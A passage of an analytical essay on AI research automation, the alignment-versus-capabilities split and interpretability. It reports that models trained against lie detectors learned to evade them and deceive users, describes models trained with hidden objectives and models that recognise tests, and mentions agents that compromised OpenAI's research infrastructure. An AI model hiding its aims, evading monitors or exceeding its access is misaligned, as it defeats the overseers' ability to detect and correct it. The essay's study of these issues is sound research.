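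The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1 per cent. Suppose 1 per cent better algorithms make a model 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of improvement in algorithms by 0.6 per cent. The strength of this loop is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The existing level of algorithms also affects how fast researchers can improve them, and studies of other industries suggest that this effect is well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find. If it is 0.4, the total is 0.7. Growth slows down when the total is below 1, unless the company keeps adding people or chips, and speeds up without these additions when the total is above 1.

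In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues found that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI R&D at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports from engineers who use AI suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9 per cent compound to about 2.4 times the original productivity, compared with about 4 times for gains of 15 per cent.

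This is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration now, but it supports the critics' weaker premise that better models speed up further research. The gain per point also seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. They stress that the data and the model are very uncertain. Engineers may also misjudge their own productivity.

The calibration leaves out the loop through revenue because it is slower. In the fuller model, the loops' strengths add up, and progress keeps accelerating if the total exceeds 1. A gain of 9 per cent against a threshold of 15 implies a strength of about 0.6 for the research loop, so the loops in which revenue pays for chips and data would have to contribute more than about 0.4 to sustain the acceleration. Data centres take time to build, so these loops could add little in any one month but matter a great deal over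 several years.

Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration, much as the work left to people limits what automation can achieve. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI improves only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. AI could improve rapidly at the narrow tasks but less at the rest. The research loop could then accelerate while agents became hardly any more helpful with the fuzzy tasks in alignment.

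### What happened to OpenAI's 20 per cent

In 2023, OpenAI tried to settle alignment's share of its computing power in advance by pledging some to its Superalignment team. thezvi called the pledge a real and meaningful commitment, and Leike wrote at the time that it was probably more than humanity had ever spent on alignment research.

But the pledge was smaller than it sounded because, as thezvi noted, it covered four years but promised only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured, not a fifth of whatever it would have later. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's computing power grew at that rate, 20 per cent of its 2023 total would be about 6 per cent of the total a year later, 1.8 per cent after two years and 0.6 per cent after three. The wording also doesn't make clear whether the team would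 get the full amount every year or a quarter of it.

The team apparently never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs and that its total had never come close to 20 per cent. Leike also wrote when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month, with more than three years of the pledge left to run.

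### What would bind a laboratory to switch

Supporters can reply that today's split matters less than the split at the critical time. Early agents may not help much with alignment, so a company could use them mainly for capabilities and move most of them to safety work once they were good enough. Finnveden's coalition, which spends its whole lead on alignment, would be an extreme case of this.

A switch like this is technically possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. A company could redirect much of the rest to different experiments without abandoning a training run halfway.

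OpenAI showed in the summer of 2026 that it could redirect work quickly. After discovering on 20 July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training and restored it with new restrictions. Until 6 August, most of the GPU time for reinforcement-learning experiments with its Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements.

On 7 August OpenAI further restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, GPU time for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the workloads OpenAI analysed. GPU time for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of that fall. These figures imply that total GPU time in those workloads fell by only about 2 per cent.

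OpenAI concludes that when new controls restrict one use of computing power, researchers will find others. It does not report how much of that other work was safety research. A rule against using the most capable model for some experiments can therefore reduce one risk without giving alignment more resources.

A company that voluntarily shifts research towards alignment can lose its lead to a competitor. Suppose two companies both use agents that multiply research by 5. One is three months ahead at the pre-automation pace and raises alignment's share of its research from 5 to 50 per cent, while its rival stays at 5 per cent. The leader's capabilities research then goes 2.6 times as fast as before automation, and its rival's goes 5 times as fast. The rival catches up in about five and a half weeks. A company that expects this may put off the shift, especially since its agents become good enough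 for alignment research just when they are most valuable for capabilities research.

A company also has to recognise the critical time. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticises a 2026 Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI R&D could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. METR was reviewing claims about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but the same problem applies to any company that plans to switch only at full automation, because much of the time it meant to use could be gone by then.

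OpenAI promises to respond "appropriately" to an unacceptable safety risk, including by slowing or stopping development. But OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable, and the promise doesn't set a minimum share of investment for alignment. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI also wants companies to be legally required to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. This would show the public how fast automation is advancing, but it wouldn't determine what the AI agents work on.

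Anthropic's 14-day rule is closer to a commitment about allocation, although the company can change it. Anthropic also expects its published figures to shift if companies coordinate on a slower pace, which suggests that competition partly explains the current split. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these, but the evaluators could reveal a broken promise only if Anthropic had first promised a particular share.

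The failed pledge shows that such a promise would need to state a share of the company's current computing power, not of what the company had at an earlier date, and define what counts as alignment work. Someone outside the company would need access to the records. The company would also have to face consequences for breaking the promise, because otherwise it could drop the commitment when keeping it became expensive.

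### Measuring the split

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes fourteen measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. The measures cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI progresses, and whether human oversight keeps up.

| Source of data | Proposed measures | Use for comparing safety with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; performance of AI, people and mixed teams; how often safeguards catch deliberate sabotage; tests for misalignment; yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result | Researchers can compare AI's performance on safety and capabilities tasks |
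| Staff surveys | AI use and time saved; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies can compare time saved by different teams |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; AI's attempts to subvert research | Little direct use |
| Organisation | Number, seniority and performance of researchers; computing power by activity; computing's share of R&D spending; what AI may do without approval | Companies can report headcount by team |

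A company could combine several of these measures to estimate a/c. Suppose its survey shows that AI tools make safety researchers 1.7 times as productive and capabilities researchers 2.5 times, while the safety team grows from 50 to 100 people and the capabilities teams from 950 to 1,200. Safety work then goes 3.4 times as fast as before and capabilities work about 3.2 times, so a/c is slightly above 1. If the company had used only the survey, it would have estimated a/c at about 0.7, and if it had used only headcounts, at about 1.6.

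This estimate would still measure labour rather than progress. The paper recommends surveys as one of the easiest places to start, but warns that people can misjudge how much time AI saves them. Experiments that compare AI with people and with mixed teams would give better evidence, but they cost more, and most existing research benchmarks focus on software engineering. The paper therefore calls for more tests of safety tasks, such as interpretability, and of judgements about which ideas to pursue.

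The proposed breakdown of computing power separates activities such as initial training, experiments and running internal agents, but it does not separate safety from capabilities. A company could report a large increase in internal agent use without revealing which field the agents worked on. Splitting each category into safety and capabilities would fix this, and Anthropic's July estimate shows that a company can produce at least a rough figure.

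Companies may not want to publish such data, because it can reveal their strategy and resources. The paper suggests that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. Outsiders would still need a way to check these figures, since companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid regulation.

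Even accurate figures could come too late, because many of them measure automation that has already happened. If research still depends on one task that only people can do, such as choosing its overall direction, a company could report a high level of automation even though its research hasn't sped up much. Automating that last task could then speed up research greatly while barely changing the reported level.

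## Working on interpretability while others automate capabilities

Most safety researchers have no say in how a company divides its agents' time, but they can choose what they work on themselves. The proposed division of labour, in which companies automate ML research and safety researchers work on techniques such as interpretability, depends on four claims:

- Some techniques help alignment a lot and capabilities only a little.
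- Capabilities researchers will automate ML research without help from safety researchers.
- Safety researchers will be able to apply the resulting tools to their own techniques.
- What people learn about today's models will still hold for later ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on their progress in automation, which are now good evidence that it doesn't need safety researchers' help. Companies may also remove obstacles to alignment research, though perhaps too late, as Carlsmith warned. The other claims depend on what interpretability researchers do and who else can use the results.

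### Reading a model's internals

When a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers first tried to interpret these numbers one neuron at a time. This sometimes worked. For example, OpenAI found a neuron that responds to Canada. But most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern spread across many neurons.

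A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. From the activations x it calculates the strength of each of a large number of features, f = max(0, Wx + b), and then uses the strengths to rebuild the activations as x̂ = Df + d. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts W, b, D and d to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σf.

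The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second is a penalty for using features. Suppose one set of features has an error of 1.0 and strengths that add up to 4, and another has an error of 0.6 and strengths that add up to 12. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.4 and 1.8, so training favours the simpler set. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 1.04 and 0.72, so training favours the more accurate one.

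In 2024 Anthropic applied this method to a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on each token. The features explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. Researchers could test what a feature meant by changing its strength. When they turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

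Anthropic then traced how features affect one another. In 2025 it asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The researchers said the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

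Alignment researchers want to use interpretability to find out what a model is trying to do. Marks and colleagues tested this directly in a 2025 audit, in which Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and four teams investigated it. Three of the teams found the objective. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The other three could look inside the model, but they could also search its training data, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

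In 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and it gave autoencoders a lower priority. Linear probes are a simpler method that looks for a single direction in a model's activations separating two kinds of text. But researchers can only use a probe to look for something they have thought of and have examples of, while an autoencoder might reveal something unexpected.

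### A check on alignment, not a way to produce it

Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that it would be "insane" not to look inside models, since researchers can measure and change every part of them. He thought any progress in interpretability could help people check whether other alignment methods had worked. But he didn't see how even excellent interpretability would solve alignment, because people who understood a model might still not know how to change it. He also thought it plausible that people could align a human-level automated researcher well enough without any interpretability.

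He warned developers not to train a model against the tools they use to check it, because that would probably make the tools useless. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is misaligned, and a company has a tool that flags 90 per cent of misaligned models and 10 per cent of aligned ones. If the tool does not flag the model, the chance of misalignment falls to 0.02/0.74, or about 2.7 per cent.

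Now suppose the company trains the model against the tool. In half of the cases where the model would have been misaligned, this fixes the problem. In the other half, the model learns to hide its misalignment, and the tool flags only 10 per cent of those cases. The chance of misalignment is now 10 per cent, and it stays at 10 per cent after the tool finds nothing, because the tool flags aligned and misaligned models equally often. The training has halved the risk, but the tool no longer gives the company any evidence about whether the model is misaligned.

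The temptation is understandable because the untouched tool would flag the model 26 per cent of the time, and the company would then need another way to fix the model or show that the alarm was false.

### Using internal signals in training

Developers have started to use interpretability in training anyway, at least in research. In 2025 Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave used a lie detector that reads a model's activations to help decide which answers to reward. With one kind of reinforcement learning, some of the resulting models failed in the way Leike warned about, evading the detector and deceiving users more than 85 per cent of the time. But the models became honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong penalty kept them close to the original model.

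In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reward Google's Gemma 3 12B for correcting claims that were probably false. The trained model was 58 per cent less likely to hallucinate than the original when it ran with the probes, and it did as well as before on standard benchmarks. Because the probes read a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training couldn't evade them by changing its own activations, but it could still learn to write falsehoods that they missed.

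Another approach edits the model's activations during training instead of rewarding the model for passing a test. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues found directions in the activations associated with such answers and removed them while training the model. This cut misaligned answers to about a tenth, and the model still learned its task.

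Supporters of this research can point out that alignment lacks good training signals, especially where people can't judge a model's answers. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) collected opinions from the field, including those of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who made a case for trying to combine interpretability with RLHF. He thought the combination could easily improve both alignment and capabilities, and that it was important to find out whether it works or "just breaks the interpretability techniques and makes the failures more subtle".

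Critics worry about the method being used outside the laboratory. In 2025, the blogger thezvi called training on such signals "the most forbidden technique" because developers will need to trust those signals later. Hobbhahn and Chan had recommended keeping some alignment tests in reserve for the same reason.

Reserving some tools for checking is a sensible compromise, but it works only if they rely on different evidence from the tools used in training. If two probes learn nearly the same direction, training against one will also spoil the other. Small experiments on open models seem worthwhile, since they can show when evasion occurs. A company that used every tool it had to train its best model would be taking a much larger risk, and it has a commercial reason to do so because it wants products that hallucinate less.

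### What the H3 and Hyena papers credit

Fewer hallucinations are one example of how interpretability can also benefit capabilities. The best-documented case concerns the design of the models themselves.

Most language models are transformers. Their central operation, attention, compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. State-space models instead keep a running summary of the text. They need less computation on long texts but used to be worse at language.

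In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will come next. They argued that these heads explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, took two small tasks from this line of work. In one, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In the other, called associative recall, it has to remember several pairs of tokens and supply the partner of a given one.

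Existing state-space models did badly on both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked ways to remember a token after a particular event and to compare tokens across a text, so they designed a new layer, H3, that can do both. They tested small two-layer models on the tasks and models with about 125 million parameters on web text. The last column gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

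| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 plus two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Much of the apparent gain from the interpretability finding behind H3 was also available by keeping a little attention. H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between Gated State Spaces and the transformer, but its advantage over Gated State Spaces shrank to 0.2 points once both designs had two attention layers.

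Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, went further in the same direction. They used test tasks they describe as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" to identify three properties that make attention work well. For example, attention can connect any two points in a text, and it needs no extra parameters for longer texts. The resulting Hyena design matched a transformer of 335 million parameters with 20 per cent less training computation. Its central operation was about 100 times as fast as optimised attention on texts of 64,000 tokens.

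Both papers therefore credit interpretability with showing what a replacement for attention has to do, but the mathematics of the new layers came from earlier work on state-space models and signal processing. Poli and colleagues also built directly on H3, so the two cases are not independent. The same researchers might have found the associative recall problem without the induction-head paper, though somewhat later, since DeepMind researchers were already using it to test neural networks' memory in 2014, before induction heads were identified.

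Mamba, a well-known state-space design from 2023, builds on the H3 layer, and Tri Dao helped develop both. Nvidia has since combined Mamba layers with attention in its Nemotron 3 models. Interpretability has therefore contributed something to models that people use. This contribution seems much smaller than RLHF's, though it is hard to say how many weeks or months it saved.

### The 2023 debate about publishing

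These papers appeared while interpretability researchers were debating how openly to publish. Hobbhahn and Chan reported that induction heads had been a core motivation for two recent capabilities papers, and that the papers' authors had confirmed this. Otherwise, the pair thought that interpretability had led to very few capability gains, and that most advances had come from broad ideas and trial and error, without a detailed understanding of neural networks.

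They doubted the spillover to capabilities would stay small. Better interpretability tools would give capabilities researchers more insights and let them see sooner whether training had taught a model a particular skill. If a tool's value for capabilities rises with its value for alignment, the small spillover so far may only mean that the tools were not yet good.

One participant in the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* described alignment and capabilities as "all one tech tree". He thought that proper alignment might require understanding a language model well enough to write an equally good one by hand, and that anyone who understood that much could probably also build much better models. On this view, once interpretability is strong enough to help much with safety, it also helps with capabilities.

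This is a serious objection to the idea that a technique can help only alignment, but it assumes that alignment needs complete understanding. A company can learn that a model recognises a test without being able to write the model by hand. As Lermen's figures for Mythos Preview showed, probes can detect such awareness far more often than the model mentions it. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly consider probes and other detection methods less risky than fundamental insights into how networks work, which could lead to new designs.

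Another commenter thought publishing was clearly good for relative progress because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities. But publishing an insight raises a/c only if it helps alignment researchers proportionally more than capabilities researchers, which can't be determined from the size of the fields.

Publishing also improves the tools. A writer quoted in the discussion compared interpretability software to early cars, which became useful through thousands of small changes. He would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Capabilities would make 5.5 years of progress in five, so c would be 1.1. In the ratio model, the trade is worthwhile only if the tools also make alignment research more than 10 per cent faster, which seems likely if they work as he hopes.

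A university lecturer wanted to recruit colleagues who already published capabilities papers. He expected them to choose interpretability topics useful for both alignment and capabilities, but thought this would still be better than the work they were doing. If he is right, even a topic with fairly large spillover into capabilities could slow capabilities progress.

Soares would have preferred a large interpretability community that shared its research internally and promised not to use it for capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case, with researchers first showing risky findings to a few trusted people and publishing the rest widely. This is reasonable, but it depends on predicting which findings are risky, and few people would have expected a paper on induction heads to inspire a rival to attention. Nanda thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing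 what to publish, since work too harmful to publish is usually not worth doing.

Companies also have their own reasons to fund interpretability. Amodei points out that it could help where the law requires explanations for decisions, and could help scientists understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins. Safety researchers may therefore contribute most by looking for deception and hidden aims, which customers are less likely to pay for.

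### Too many features for people to read

Interpretability can't keep up with new models if people do all the work. If a person needs ten minutes to label a feature, labelling the 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 2,800 working years, or nearly five years for all 600 people in the alignment field. Leike told 80,000 Hours that a good method has to be detailed enough not to miss anything important and also cover the whole network, since what researchers are looking for could be anywhere in it.

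In 2023 his team at OpenAI tried to do both by having GPT-4 explain all of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages of text along with a neuron's activity on each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on new text. The closer the prediction was to the real activity, the higher the explanation scored.

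Most explanations were poor. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Leike thought running the method on GPT-4 itself was possible, but not worth the cost until the explanations improved. He was also uneasy about the score because it came from a model's predictions, not from people, and a system that maximised it might not produce what people wanted.

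Researchers have since used the same approach to label sparse autoencoder features, which usually have clearer meanings than neurons. They have also begun to automate whole investigations. In 2025 Anthropic tested an AI agent on the model with the hidden objective that the human teams had audited. The agent, which could question the model and look at its features, found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

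Better interpretability tools don't automatically make agents better at finding hidden behaviours in models. *AuditBench*, published in 2026, provides 56 models with hidden behaviours for comparing tools. Some tools that did well on their own helped an agent much less than expected, and agents did best with tools that prompted the model with a wide variety of questions without looking inside it. Interpretability therefore may not be the most useful technique once automation arrives. But researchers had planted the behaviours in these models, and questions might be less effective at exposing a model that deliberately hid its aims.

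This history supports the idea that safety researchers can borrow tools. OpenAI trained GPT-4 as a general model, and the interpretability team only had to give it a new task. Any later model that is better at reading text and writing code can take over that task. The set-up from Anthropic's August experiments could also work for interpretability if researchers supplied a good way to score the results.

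Access to the best research models is less certain, because companies may keep them to themselves or release them with limited research abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A division of labour between companies and independent safety researchers works only if the companies share these models.

### Whether today's findings will last

Researchers have to train a new autoencoder for each new model, and the labels for one model's features don't carry over to the next. Methods also change quickly. Within about two years, researchers moved from studying neurons to training autoencoders and then to tracing features across layers.

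General findings seem to last longer. Researchers have found induction heads in many transformers, and Leike mentioned that some detectors in artificial vision networks, such as edge detectors, also exist in animals. One participant in the publication debate added that people describe features in language models using ideas from earlier work on vision.

But a different design could make some of this knowledge obsolete. H3 and Hyena do the job of induction heads without attention, so researchers trying to understand them would have to look for a different mechanism. Another participant in the debate described a repeating pattern in which understanding a network helps someone build a more complicated one that nobody understands yet. This kind of spillover brings dangerous systems closer and reduces the value of what alignment researchers have learned.

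If ten people work on interpretability for three years and agents then make this work ten times as fast, the same ten people could repeat it all in less than four months. Early work is therefore worth doing mainly when it can't wait. It may be one step in a long series, help people decide which questions to give the agents, or help with models already in use.

### Better measures and less recognisable tests

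Measuring alignment is another candidate besides interpretability. Leike said in 2023 that he worried much more about being able to tell precisely how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned. He argued that few people would release a model they knew wanted to take over, so much of the risk comes from uncertainty. Cotton-Barratt thinks better specifications of what to measure become more valuable as agents take over the experiments. For example, a new measure could give a model opportunities to mislead its developers and record how its honesty changes with how easily they would notice.

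A related task is to build tests that models don't recognise as tests. In 2023 Leike thought models still knew little about their own situation, but said it would be "a different ballgame" once they knew more, which has since happened to some extent. Researchers could measure success on the scale Needham and colleagues used. If the tests were perfectly disguised, a model's score for recognising them would fall to 0.5, the level of guessing.

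| | Interpretability | Better alignment measures | Less recognisable tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could add | Evidence that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal | A better target for automated researchers | Evidence of how a model behaves when it thinks the situation is real |
| How it could help capabilities | New designs, and faster diagnosis of failed training | Little, unless the measure also rewards general ability | Realistic test environments can also train agents to do office work or programming |
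| What could spoil it | Training against the tools | Agents that raise the score without improving alignment | Models that learn to spot the new tests |
| What agents can do | Label features and run audits | Look for ways to exploit a measure | Write and revise scenarios |

Better measures seem to fit this division of labour best. They have the least obvious spillover into capabilities, and they become more useful as other people's agents improve. They are also the hardest of the three to automate, because someone has to judge whether a number measures what people care about. Tests that models don't recognise are more urgent, since models already recognise some existing tests. Probes can help check whether models recognise the new ones.

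### Who would direct the agents

One objection to this argument is that if safety researchers leave automation to others, nobody will be ready to direct it at safety when it arrives. Companies will have spent years learning how to assign capabilities tasks to agents, check the results and catch cheating, but they may not have done the same for interpretability. The period when that experience matters most may be short.

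Leike wanted his team to be "on the ball" for this reason. He told 80,000 Hours that the team had already tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research, including by training it on alignment data, but it hadn't been very useful. They planned to try again with each new model. He also preferred to work at an AI company because his team could study a model's weaknesses for months before its release.

Supporters of the division of labour can answer that directing agents in a subject requires knowing it well. Someone who has spent years on interpretability will be better at choosing questions for an automated researcher and noticing when its answers are wrong. Africa argues that as the cost of carrying out research falls, experienced people who can set its direction become much more valuable, and he wants funders to invest in them instead of in people to run experiments. On that view, working on interpretability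 is a way to prepare. But an expert who has never supervised a hundred agents may not know how they cheat or which tasks they can't yet do.

In the earlier example, once agents are available, the team of ten researchers can do 100 researcher-years of work a year if it knows how to use them and only ten if it doesn't. Each month of delay in learning to use them therefore loses 7.5 researcher-years. If all ten people spent the previous three years preparing, they would give up 30 researcher-years of interpretability work, so preparing would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than four months of delay. If two people prepared while eight worked on interpretability, they would give up six researcher-years, and preventing three and a half weeks of delay would be enough.

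A small group can therefore do the preparation while most safety researchers work on something else. The group would have to practise with the best models available, so it would need to work at an AI company or have an agreement with one.
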